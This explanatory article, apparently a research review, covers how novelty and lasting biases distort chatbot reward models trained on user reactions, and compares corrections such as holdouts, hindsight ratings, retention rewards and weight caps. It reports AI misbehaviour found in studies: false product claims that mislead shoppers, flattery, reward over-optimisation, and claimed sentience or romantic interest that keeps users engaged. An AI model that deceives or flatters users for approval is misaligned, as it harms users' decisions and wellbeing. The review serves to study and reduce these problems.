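| Facebook removed some quality measures from its ranking for a random group | After one month, activity was up, with about 0.4% more posts seen | After two years, activity was lower |
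| YouTube ranked "trashy" or "tabloid-style" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was above that of a holdout |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into rewording searches | Users came back less often |

A *holdout* is a randomly chosen group of users from whom a company withholds a change for a long time, so that it can compare them with everyone else. Facebook's holdout group went without some of the quality measures applied to other users. Most of the early gain came from removing the measures against clickbait and against sites that exist mainly to show ads.

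The later Facebook and YouTube results are less well documented than the early ones, and neither comes with a figure for its size. Cunningham and colleagues took Facebook's two-year result from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and YouTube's results from remarks by its employee Cristos Goodrow in a book by John Doerr.

These cases differ from the fading novelty of the Pinterest badges. When novelty fades, people lose interest in something but may still like it a little. Facebook's users may have learned that the posts were often disappointing, and then trusted the whole site less. Google found something similar with ads. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) concluded that people learned to ignore ads or pay more attention to them depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. Google therefore halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

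The staggered comparison would be negative in both situations, since experienced users would respond less than newcomers. To tell the two apart, a company also has to compare the experienced users with people who never got the change. Users whose gain shrinks from 7% to 2.5% are still above that group, whereas Facebook's users eventually fell below it.

### Which pattern chatbots might follow

Sigerson and colleagues say only that "a similar problem may exist" for chatbots, where developers change the model or its standing instructions instead of a ranking. None of the public results they cite comes from a chatbot, so any prediction about chatbots depends on how closely changes to an assistant resemble changes to other products.

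The effect of a warmer or more playful tone seems most like that of Pinterest's badges, because both faded during the period studied but did not disappear. In the four-week UK trial, warm assistants lost a little under two thirds of their lead in engagement ratings, and the gain from badges shrank by the same proportion. The matching proportions are a coincidence, since the two studies used different measures and covered different lengths of time.

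Changes in accuracy or honesty should have effects more like those of Bing's worse search results. A chatbot that gives poorer answers may get more follow-up messages at first, then fewer visits once people stop trusting it. This depends on people noticing that the answers are poorer. A Facebook user learns within seconds that a headline oversold its story, but the harm from flattering advice often appears much later, and the user may not trace it back to the chatbot. A reversal could therefore come much later than in Facebook's test, or never. Users returned more often to OpenAI's flattering model during its A/B test, but that doesn't show whether the increase would eventually have reversed.

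The response to a useful new ability might grow as people discover what they can do with it, as it did with WeChat's shortcuts. Reactions from the first few days would then underrate the change.

Long tests are also harder to run on assistants because the models change so often. A two-year holdout would leave some people with a badly outdated product. A company could avoid this by holding one trait constant across models. It could give a random group a plainer tone in every new version, move some of that group to a warmer tone each month, and compare their reactions with those of people who had the warmer tone from the start.

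## Corrections that adjust the reaction data

A company that wants to train on settled approval could try to correct its users' reactions before the reward model learns from them. The Digg study suggests dividing the reactions by the curve along which attention fades, if that curve is known.

This would help to compare Digg stories of different ages. On the curve Wu and Huberman fitted, a story completes 47% of the growth in the logarithm of its votes in the first hour and 73% within three hours. If a one-hour-old story and a three-hour-old story have each doubled their votes, the younger should end with about 4.4 times its starting votes and the older with about 2.6 times.

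Dividing reactions by the curve gives the wrong number for an assistant. In the earlier example, warm praise for job applications went from 8 thumbs-ups per 100 replies to 5, so its curve fell to 0.625. Dividing 5 by 0.625 gives 8 again, the approval the praise would get if it were still new. To estimate settled approval, the company would have to multiply the early reactions by 0.625 instead. If it used 0.625 for every style, a plain style with a steady 6 would drop to 3.75 and fall behind the praise, which would be at 5. A separate curve for each style avoids this error, but fitting one means following users until their reactions settle, and by then the company has measured settled approval directly.

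Extrapolating from the first week is risky. Chen and colleagues built a LinkedIn program that flags novelty effects by modeling the effect on day $t$ as the sum of a constant, a slowly fading term such as $1/t^{0.35}$ and a quickly fading one such as $1/t^2$. If a style's advantage falls from 3 thumbs-ups per 100 replies on day 1 to 2 on day 7, a curve whose only fading term is the slow one gives a long-run advantage of 1.0, while a curve with only the fast one gives 2.0. The two curves differ by at most a third of a thumbs-up per 100 replies during the week, so noisy data could easily fit both. Chen and colleagues also warn that daily effects can't be used to measure the size of a novelty effect, because each day's users include both newcomers and people who have seen the change many times.

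### Leaving out early reactions

Discarding reactions from the first days after a launch takes less work and requires no curve. It removes much of the excitement about the launch, along with reactions from people who came only to try the new version. Sadeghi and colleagues similarly advise that if users' responses are still changing during a product test, the test should run until the effect settles.

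Days since launch are a poor measure of exposure because occasional users can take months to get used to a style. The style is also new to people who join after the launch, so their initial enthusiasm appears in the later data.

The company could instead discard each user's first 20 encounters with a style. For the invented style B, which starts at 65% approval and settles at 57%, this would leave a novelty bonus of at most half a percentage point. But the reward model would learn only what heavy users like.

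A compromise is to keep early reactions but limit their share. Nie and colleagues balance Meta's training data in this way for other purposes. They take no more than 3% of conversations from any one character, which would also limit the effect of a craze, and require at least 10% to be the first turn of a conversation. If a company limited reactions from the first 20 encounters to 10% of its data on style B and took the rest from the next 80, the average bonus would be only about a third of a point. Style B would then correctly score below style A, which has a steady 60%.

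### Exposure count as an input

The company could also keep all the reactions and give the reward model each user's exposure count. When the model later scores replies for training, the company would set the count to the same value for everyone, such as 50. A model that had learned how approval of style B fades would then score style B at 57.0%, even if most of the reactions came from newcomers.

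YouTube used a similar method in the recommendation system that Covington and Adams (2016) described in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. According to a blog post with the same title (2016), the model was trained with the age of each example as an input, and YouTube set the age to zero when making predictions. YouTube wanted to stop the model from favouring the past and have it recommend new videos that users wanted to watch, which is the opposite of removing novelty.

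Search companies have used related models to separate a result's relevance from its position on the page. In a *two-tower model*, one part scores the result, another scores its position, and the model adds the two scores. An assistant's reward model can't just add a score for exposure, because setting the exposure count to 50 would then lower every style's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The model has to learn that approval fades more for some styles than for others.

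Even a model that can learn this may fail to separate the effects of exposure and taste. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) describes the equivalent problem in search. If the search engine that collected the clicks already put relevant results at the top, the model can attribute the effect of relevance to position. Earlier researchers had found that a two-tower model ranked Baidu's results only marginally better than a model without correction, and suggested this problem as a possible reason.

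An assistant that adapts to its users would create the same difficulty. People who like jokes would get more of them, so most reactions at high exposure counts would come from people who like jokes. Scoring everyone at a count of 50 would then overrate the jokes. In simulations, *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) found that when a two-tower model's assumptions about users were wrong, its errors grew as the order of the results became less random. Randomly varying exposure would reduce this problem for an assistant.

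New styles are also a problem because nobody has encountered them 50 times. The model can only predict how approval of a new style will fade by using data on older styles. If approval of those styles fell by 8 points but approval of the new one will not fall, the model's score for the new style will be too low.

### Equal exposure and too few hearts

A simpler approach is to compare replies only when users have seen their styles equally often. This prevents a company from comparing a style on its second encounter with one on its five-hundredth. It also cancels any novelty bonus that fades equally for both. But the company should compare them after many exposures, because the style with the larger bonus still has an advantage at the first encounter.

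The main obstacle is that users leave few reactions. In Meta's test of hearts, about 0.1% of the baseline's replies received one, and the version trained hardest on hearts raised that rate by 28%. With a million prompts per version, that is about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,280 for the trained version. By the formula that Han and colleagues used, the difference is 5.9 standard errors, far more than would be expected by chance.

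Now suppose the company splits each version's prompts into ten equal groups by exposure. Each group has 100,000 prompts, with about 100 hearts for the baseline and 128 for the new version. The difference in standard errors is

$$\frac{128-100}{\sqrt{128+100}} \;\approx\; 1.9$$

This is just below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The figure for the moderate version, which had a gain of 9.7%, is only 0.7.

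Detecting a decline across the groups is harder still. Suppose the gain falls steadily from 28% in the least exposed group to 10% in the most exposed. The first and last groups then differ by 18 hearts, with a standard error of about 21. Fitting a straight line through all ten groups gives a slope only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Using two large groups instead of ten doesn't help, because the difference between them is only 1.1 standard errors.

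The company would need about five million prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting this decline. Meta could collect that many, but a service with 100,000 replies a day from each version would need more than seven weeks to do so. If a few enthusiastic users give many of the hearts, even five million prompts per version is not enough.

### Two replies for the same user

Users nearly always answer when shown two replies and asked which is better. If they prefer one style 53% of the time, about 2,200 independent choices give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Excitement about a launch affects both replies equally, so it cancels out, and showing the replies in random order keeps reading order from favoring either style.

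Comparing replies doesn't remove the novelty of a particular style. In the earlier example, style B won the first eight comparisons. The company could let people use style B for 20 ordinary replies before asking them to compare it with A. This works only for people who stay that long, and seeing the two replies together may make users notice differences they would otherwise ignore.

A less intrusive version would randomly choose one of the two styles for each reply and compare each user's reactions to them. With one heart per thousand replies, though, very few users would give enough hearts for a comparison, so this method suits more common signals, such as whether the user continues the conversation.

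### Weighting reactions that rarely appear

Search engines have a well-tested method of correcting for missing clicks. People rarely look far down a list of results, so a good result in tenth place gets few clicks. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) divides each click by the probability that the user looked at that position, a method called *inverse propensity scoring*. If only one user in five looks at tenth place, a click there counts five times. The method requires that every relevant result has some chance of being seen, and that this chance depends only on things the company can observe. Joachims and his colleagues estimated these chances by moving results into the top position at random in a small pilot experiment.

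Users differ in how readily they click a reaction. Suppose one user gives a heart to half of the replies they like in the first week but to only a tenth of them in the fifth. If the company knew those rates, it could correct for this decline by counting each first-week heart twice and each fifth-week heart ten times.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to language models. It treats the probability of a signal, such as copying a reply, as the probability that the user liked the reply times the probability that the user was inclined to act. Its method, ImplicitRM, estimates both. If these are 60% and 10%, a user who didn't copy the reply still has about a 57% chance of having liked it. The method trains on these estimates instead of counting every uncopied reply as a failure, then updates them and repeats.

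The team tested ImplicitRM by hiding some of the positive labels in three public datasets. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained, where 1 would be perfect.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

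Inverse propensity scoring alone helped little, and on HelpSteer it did worse than no correction. Wang and colleagues explain that such methods still treat missing reactions as dislikes. ImplicitRM did much better, but a real company would face a problem that the averages don't show. If a user has a 60% chance of liking a reply and a 10% chance of acting when they like it, they will copy it 6% of the time. The same is true if the two chances are reversed, so clicks alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart. Asking a random sample of users whether they liked a reply would help.

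Large weights also make the results unstable. If 90 hearts count once and 10 count 50 times, the 100 hearts provide about as much information as 14 equally weighted ones. Capping each weight at 10 raises that number to about 33, but then the rare hearts count for too little. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that setting appropriate probabilities remains a major challenge even in recommendation systems, where researchers have used such weights for years.

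### Reactions that novelty adds

Weighting has a more basic limitation for novelty. It restores missing reactions, but a novelty bonus adds extra ones. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, studied a similar problem in search, where people click on poor results near the top because they trust the search engine. They proved that no set of inverse weights can remove this bias in general. In their model, the chance of a click on a result at position $j$ is

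$$P(\text{click}) \;=\; \alpha_j\,P(\text{relevant}) + \beta_j$$

where $\beta_j$ is the chance of a click on an irrelevant result, and $\alpha_j$ is how much relevance adds to that chance. The correction is to subtract $\beta_j$ first and then divide by $\alpha_j$.

The same reasoning applies to a new style. Suppose two new styles settle at 57% and 30%, but each gets an initial bonus of 8 points, so they start at 65% and 38%. Multiplying by 0.88 corrects the first but turns the second into 33%, while subtracting 8 points corrects both. In search, however, $\beta_j$ depends only on the position, so a company can estimate it once and use it for every result. A novelty bonus varies from style to style, so the company has to estimate it again for each one, which requires reactions from people who have got used to that style.

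### Filtering out features of style

When Nie and colleagues at Meta collected pairs of replies for annotators to rank, they filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emoji so that the reward model would not learn to rely on these features. They did this without asking whether users would tire of them. They also tracked such features of style in chosen and rejected replies, and checked the model's output after each stage of training.

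Stock phrases show why this can help with novelty. The characters wrote "OMG" in 4.14% of replies, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. A user who gets ten replies a day would see "mind blown" about every three days. A reward model that scores one conversation at a time can't detect this repetition. Nie and colleagues therefore asked annotators to flag patterns that recurred across conversations, and wrote a program to remove repeated phrases from the examples and prompts used in training. The share of repetitive phrases in live chats fell by 60%.

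A filter works only on features someone has thought to list. It also has to cover the training prompts, since Meta's characters copied emoji from earlier turns even when emoji were hidden from the reward model. Han and colleagues had less success with another kind of filter. Their heart model penalised justified refusals, and removing examples of this from its training data helped only marginally.

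Filters also remove features regardless of whether users would tire of them. If users still like a well-placed emoji after a year, removing emoji from the data lowers their long-term approval of the assistant. Filters are safest for features that nobody would miss, such as a phrase that appears in every third conversation.

### Retraining on fresh data

Meta's best evidence for using fresh data comes from comparing two models trained from the same checkpoint. Nie and colleagues trained one on prompts from conversations with the latest model and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the model trained on fresh prompts had 10.6% more engagement per active user (depth) and 1.6% more days of engagement per user (breadth).

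This comparison changed the prompts, not the reactions. It shows that a model benefits from practising on the conversations it will have, but it doesn't show that newer reactions are less affected by novelty. Both models were new to their users, so excitement about a new model should largely have cancelled out, though a taste for a particular style might not have.

How a company selects fresh prompts also matters. When Nie and colleagues chose the prompts whose replies had the lowest average scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because the reward model scored long conversations lower. They switched to prompts whose replies varied widely in score. This also protects against a craze, which raises the average score for prompts such as dog portraits but not the variation between replies to the same prompt.

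Whether frequent retraining corrects novelty bias depends on how often new styles arrive. Fresh reactions correct the early mistake if the assistant's style stays the same, but if each round introduces a new style, as in the cycle described earlier, faster retraining makes the bias worse. A style with the same bonus as B averages 1.2 points above its settled approval with 50 encounters per user between rounds, and 6.2 points above with five. The company corrects its last mistake sooner but overrates the next new style by more, so it keeps favoring styles because they are new.

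A company can avoid this by retraining on one schedule and counting reactions on another. It could retrain every week on fresh prompts but count reactions to a new style only from users who have seen it at least 20 times. A small random group of users would have to use the style long enough to supply those reactions.

### The methods compared

The table shows how well each method handles three kinds of novelty bonus: one that all replies share, one that belongs to a single style, and one that comes with a new version and becomes associated with that version's habits.

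| Method | Shared by all replies | One style | New version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting by one decay curve | Helps compare different dates | No | No | Poor; assumes everything fades alike |
| Discarding early reactions | Mostly removes it | Yes, if counted in encounters | Mostly, once excitement fades | Good first step, but favours heavy users |
| Exposure count as an input | Yes | Yes, with random exposure and long-term data | Only if users start at different times | Best in principle, hard to do well |
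| Comparing at equal exposure | Yes | Only at high counts | Only if users start at different times | Sound, but hearts are too rare for most companies |
| Two replies side by side | Yes | Only after practice with both | Mostly | Best for launches |
| Inverse weighting | Corrects clicking habits, not the bonus | No | No | Solves a different problem |
| Filtering style | No | Only for listed features | Only for listed habits | Useful for stock phrases |
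| Frequent retraining | Updates old scores | Favours the newest style | Favours the newest version | Chases novelty unless early reactions wait |

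## Corrections that reward later outcomes or limit the weight of reactions

Even if a company removed all the effects of novelty from its reaction data, it would still be training on users' lasting approval, which includes their taste for flattery. It could instead reward replies based on how they turned out, or give reactions less weight.

### Asking after the outcome is known

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a chatbot which of three models to buy. None has 8K, but the chatbot claims that one does. The shopper is pleased, clicks thumbs up and orders it. A week later, after learning that the television doesn't have 8K, the shopper would rate the chatbot much lower.

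Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method around the later rating. They argue that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the assistant can influence. Let $U(s)$ be the usefulness of an outcome $s$, $b$ the user's belief about the outcome after the chat, and $P$ the actual probabilities. The two ratings then follow different averages:

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

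Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. A false claim that raises the shopper's confidence in an unsuitable television from 30% to 90% raises $V_{\text{now}}$ from −0.4 to 0.8, but $V_{\text{later}}$ stays at −1.

Real outcomes take time, and bad advice can hurt people, so the team used a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to simulate both the shopper and the outcome. The simulated shopper talked to the assistant, chose a product or bought nothing, learned whether the product met the shopper's requirement, and only then judged the chat. For comparison, the team trained other assistants on judgements made before the outcome. Each of the three tasks (shopping, restaurants and online courses) had 10,000 training comparisons.

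In the shopping task, buying nothing scored 0 for usefulness, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. When the team trained Llama-2-7B with reinforcement learning on immediate judgements, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its usefulness was −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought an unsuitable product. Training on judgements made with hindsight gave a rating of 0.41 and a usefulness of 0.18.

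The method also worked when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, with a usefulness of 0.12. A poor simulator makes mistakes, but the assistant can't raise its own score by misleading a simulator that doesn't see the chat.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. The participants chose products in an imagined shop, rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase was suitable, and rated the chatbot again.

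| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have found almost no difference between the two versions.

The benefit may not extend far beyond misleading claims. When trained on shopping alone, the hindsight version averaged 0.50 on tests of factual accuracy, compared with 0.44 for the original model. Its score on a test of how much a model changes its answers to suit the user's preferences fell only from 68.5% to 66.7%.

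Shopping is also an easy case, because the outcome is clear as soon as the box arrives. Liang and colleagues proved a limit on how wrong a judgement after $N$ steps can be. If each later step counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and the benefit in any step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

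Suppose the steps are weeks, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and weekly benefits vary by up to 1 point. The total over all time can then vary by up to 10 points. A judgement after four weeks could still be wrong by 5.9 points, and one after 20 weeks by 1.1. These are worst cases, but they show why asking a month later may not be enough for advice about quitting a job.

Luck makes real outcomes noisy as well. If better advice raises an applicant's chance of an interview from 20% to 25%, a company needs about 1,100 reports for each kind of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Applicants who got the job may also be more willing to report their outcomes.

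Hindsight reduces lasting bias where users can see that pleasing advice served them badly, but it only partly reduces novelty bias. Asking later gives regular users time to get used to a style, but they may still prefer the newer of two styles that lead to equally good outcomes. The shopping study couldn't test this because it didn't follow people as they got used to a chatbot.

### Rewarding return visits

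Data on return visits are easier to collect than reports of outcomes. Han and colleagues compared new Meta AI users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A 10 percentage point increase in the share of replies that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase for thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The team chose hearts as its reward partly because of their association with retention.

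If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds of staying raise that share to only 31.6%. In Meta's live test, even the version trained most heavily on hearts raised the share of replies that received a heart by only 0.028 percentage points. If hearts caused people to stay, a gain of that size would keep roughly 5 more users in every 100,000.

The correlation is also weak evidence that hearts cause people to stay. The regression controlled for several factors, including how many prompts users sent and images they requested on the first day. But someone who already enjoys chatbots or has a free week will probably both give more hearts and come back more often, and training an assistant to attract hearts doesn't give users more free time.

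A company could reward retention instead of heart reactions. Han and colleagues list this as a direction for future work, but warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. A user who receives 50 replies in one week and returns the next produces a single label for all 50. If one excellent reply raises the chance of returning from 30% to 30.5%, a company would need about 130,000 users who received that reply and as many who didn't to detect the effect reliably.

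Pinterest avoids part of this problem by rewarding what users do between a click and a return weeks later. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for engaging more deeply within a visit and for using Pinterest in ways that go beyond a person's established interests, along with signals for negative patterns. In live tests, these rewards improved measures of engagement and retention. However, Pinterest only recommends existing images, whereas an assistant can invent a new kind of reply to earn the reward.

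Rewarding retention removes much of the novelty bias if the company waits long enough to measure it, because users who came only for the novelty will have left. Two weeks is long enough for someone who chats ten times a day but not for someone who chats once a week. Rewarding retention doesn't remove lasting bias, since people may return for flattery for years.

### Predicting the long term from the first week

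Companies often can't wait months, so they use a *surrogate*, a short-term measurement that predicts a long-term outcome. A *surrogate index* combines several. In the method of the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, a company takes old records and fits a prediction of the long-term outcome $Y$ from short-term measurements $S$ and user characteristics $X$:

$$h(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S, X\,]$$

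A short test then compares the average of $h$ between users of the new version and users of the old one. For an assistant, $S$ might be first-week hearts, messages and visits, and $Y$ might be activity six months later.

Sigerson and colleagues list the assumptions behind this method, which many participants in their industry workshop doubted. The first is that nothing unmeasured affects both the short-term measurements and the outcome. Users' free time violates this assumption because it can affect both, as it does with hearts and retention. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, predictions from ordinary user records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with many controls.

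The method also assumes that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the measurements in $S$. If flattery leads people to make bad decisions and they lose trust in the assistant four months later, first-week hearts and visits will not reflect that loss. A permanent change also breaks this assumption, because users keep experiencing it after the test week.

Finally, the relationship in the old records has to hold for the new change. A rule learned from changes to notifications may fail for a change to ranking, and a rule learned from an assistant's old models may fail for a new model.

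A simpler option is to predict a later outcome from the same measure taken early, such as predicting later visits from visits in the first week. Workshop participants agreed that this is often hard to improve on. At Netflix, early launch decisions matched later ones in 95% of tests, so a more complex index could have improved at most one decision in twenty. However, participants expected the simple measure to do worse for radical changes to a product, which may include replacing an assistant's model.

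Companies can learn surrogates from past experiments instead of ordinary records, and the participants preferred this method. It requires at least as many long experiments as there are measurements in the index, and few companies have enough. Also, if one group contains keener users by chance, its first-week hearts and later visits will both be high, so the two effects will appear related even if the change did nothing. A company can avoid this error by randomly splitting each experiment in two and comparing short-term effects in one half with long-term effects in the other.

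Even a surrogate that predicted well in the past can fail once a company tries to raise it. In one participant's example, a company finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 rises, but the people who open the app because of a notification are not the committed users who produced the original pattern.

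Training an assistant on a surrogate could cause the same failure without anyone intending it. Suppose past changes in tone kept 40% of their first-week gain in approval, so a company multiplies every new gain by 0.4. Training then produces a gimmick that raises approval by 10 points in the first week, but only 1 point of that gain lasts. The corrected reward still gives the gimmick 4 points, more than it gives a plain improvement with a steady gain of 3. The surrogate removes novelty bias on average for changes like the old ones, but training favors replies whose scores are too high. The surrogate removes lasting bias only if the long-term outcome is free of it.

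### People who return out of habit

The main objection to rewarding retention is that people may return because they depend on the assistant. Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually occur together, but a person can want something without liking it, as in addiction. In their four-week UK trial, the appeal of warm assistants faded, yet the people who used them were more likely to want AI companionship in future. Compared with cold assistants, warm ones also raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100 and reliance on the assistant by nearly 3 points.

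The trial provides only limited evidence of dependence. The rise in sadness over the month came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and missing something pleasant isn't always unhealthy. But the team found no benefit to mental health or social life that would explain the attachment.

In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, and by the fourth week the gap was 10 points. A reward for retention would favour this group, although they came to find their conversations less helpful.

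Such a reward might encourage chatbots to express romantic interest or make false claims about their own sentience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after chatbots made false claims about their own sentience. The analysis controlled for how far the conversation had already gone, but deeply involved users may have prompted more of these messages.

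Flattery could have a similar effect. Platformer reported on a study in which people rated chatbots' replies more highly when the chatbots endorsed their behaviour. Participants also trusted these chatbots more and said they would be more likely to ask them for advice again. Rewarding return visits would therefore favour endorsement for much the same reason as rewarding thumbs-up would.

People may also return because they have lost other ways of getting help. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes users who turned to a chatbot for ordinary emotional discomfort, and warns that it can gradually displace friends and therapy. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) reviews evidence that relying on technology for mental work can erode people's skills. Someone who can no longer write a difficult letter alone will come back for help with the next one, and a company would count that visit as a success.

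The evidence on harm is mixed. OpenAI's joint research with MIT linked extended daily use to worse outcomes, but OpenAI described the link as a correlation, not a cause. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict worse mental health. Some of them may have been using chatbots to cope.

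OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) answers part of the objection. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product was often a good sign. It added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It also said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but didn't describe them.

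However, OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it saw this as evidence that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to". People had also returned more often when given the flattering update that the company withdrew that April.

Meta's researchers don't make the same distinction for their chat characters. Nie and colleagues define their goal as more engagement.

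Retention can also count against a safeguard. Fortune reported that some users who wanted to keep GPT-4o disliked its successor partly because of protections that discouraged the kind of relationships they had formed. If those users leave, training a model on retention will penalize the protections.

Developers could reduce the problem by counting a return visit as a success only if the user also says the previous visit helped. This would have caught many of the people in the UK trial who grew more attached to the assistant while liking it less. It wouldn't catch users who wrongly believe that flattering advice helped them.

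### Capping the weight of reactions

A company can also keep rewarding reactions but limit their weight. Han and colleagues gave hearts 9% of the total weight in one version and 23% in the other. They found that trying several weights effectively limited over-optimisation, and they preferred the 9% weight. Even at 9%, the share of replies containing "bye" nearly tripled.

Giving predicted reactions a small weight doesn't guarantee that they have little influence, because their influence also depends on how much the scores vary. If one reply scores 0.1 higher on helpfulness and another scores 1 higher on predicted reactions, weights of 0.7 and 0.1 turn these differences into 0.07 and 0.10, and the second reply scores higher overall. If two replies are equally helpful and safe, the one with the better predicted reaction scores higher at any weight above zero. A cap on the weight therefore reduces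 novelty bias and lasting bias but doesn't remove them.

Han and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, a stricter rule that rewards hearts only when helpfulness is already high. Suppose a user types something unintelligible. A cheerful farewell scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for hearts, and a question about what the user meant scores 0.8 and 0.1. If the company adds half the heart score to the helpfulness score, the farewell wins 0.95 to 0.85. If hearts count only when helpfulness is at least 0.7, the question wins 0.85 to 0.5.

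This rule stops the assistant from giving up much helpfulness to gain heart reactions, whether the appeal is new or lasting. Above the threshold, both biases remain. A reply in a charming new style that scored 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.5 for hearts would get 1.0 and beat the plain question. The rule relies on the helpfulness score, so if raters mistake confident flattery for help, flattering replies will pass the threshold.

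### Choosing among candidates and raising alarms

Nie and colleagues tried five reaction signals and kept two to help choose among replies the assistant had already written. They kept the chance that the user would continue the conversation and the chance of a thumbs-up because these performed most consistently.

Repeatedly choosing the best of several candidate replies can spread a new style quickly, even though the assistant can't invent an extreme reply just to score well with the reaction model. Suppose 5% of an assistant's replies use a new style, the company picks the best of four candidates, and a reply in the new style is always picked if there is one. The chance that at least one of the four uses the style is $1 - 0.95^4$, so about 19% of the chosen replies will use it. If the assistant learns to imitate the chosen replies, the share rises to 56% after a second round and 96% after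 a third.

In practice, reactions would be only one part of the ranking and the new style wouldn't always win, so it would spread more slowly. The main protection is limiting the number of rounds and checking the result between them, though neither novelty bias nor lasting bias disappears.

After version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues set a limit on how often the reward model should prefer the new version's replies to the old version's. They consider 60% ideal and treat anything above 65% as a sign of over-optimisation. They give a looser limit of 70% when discussing user reactions, so the exact number probably matters less than stopping early.

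The team also treats disagreement between reward signals as a separate warning. Version 12, for example, did far better on users' prompts than on internal ones. The team calculates win rates with two kinds of reward model, one that scores each reply alone and one that evaluates both replies together. It uses only the first for reinforcement learning, so a reply that scores well because of that model's errors may not score well with the second.

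These checks can't detect novelty if all the reward models were trained on reactions from people who were new to the style, because they will all make the same mistake. A company could make disagreement between the models more informative by training one on early reactions and another on reactions from users who have seen each style at least 50 times. For the invented style B, which starts at 65% approval and settles at 57%, the first model would give a much higher score than the second. This comparison wouldn't detect a lasting taste for flattery, which would raise both scores.

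Reactions can also warn of a bad release. Han and colleagues propose blocking any release that their heart model predicts will lower the rate of hearts, combined with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, since hearts mainly reflect a positive tone. Blocking releases automatically could be risky, because a version that corrected excessive flattery might well receive fewer hearts, as might a good version whose style users need time to get used to. It would be better for someone to read the replies before rejecting a model over a fall in hearts.

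### Surveys, raters and checkable tasks

The remaining alternatives judge replies without relying on what users happen to click. Each has a different weakness.

| Signal | Novelty bias | Lasting bias | Bias of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about a reply | Removed if the company asks after enough exposure | Mostly remains | Wording, and who answers |
| Survey about the whole product | Reduced among long-standing users | Mostly remains | Too noisy for most small changes |
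| Expert raters | Reduced | Reduced if they check facts and outcomes | Shared mistakes, and tiredness with common phrases |
| Checkable tasks | Removed | Removed for what the check covers | Favours work that a program can check |

Surveys about single items are common on social media. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used them, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. The platform chooses whom to ask, so the answers depend less on a small group of users who click often. An assistant's developer could also choose when to ask, for example after a user has seen a style 50 times. If one person in 20 answered, 20,000 questions would produce 1,000 answers, about the number of hearts that a million Meta AI replies receive.

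The wording of a survey can change what it measures. Participants found large differences between asking whether people liked a post and asking whether it was good for the world. Most answers on a five-point scale are 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to separate good videos from very good ones. A flattered user may honestly choose the top option, so a survey question doesn't by itself remove lasting bias.

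Platforms usually train a model to predict how users who weren't surveyed would answer. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Even weak predictions can help when applied to millions of posts. In a 15-day test, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts and reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms found that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

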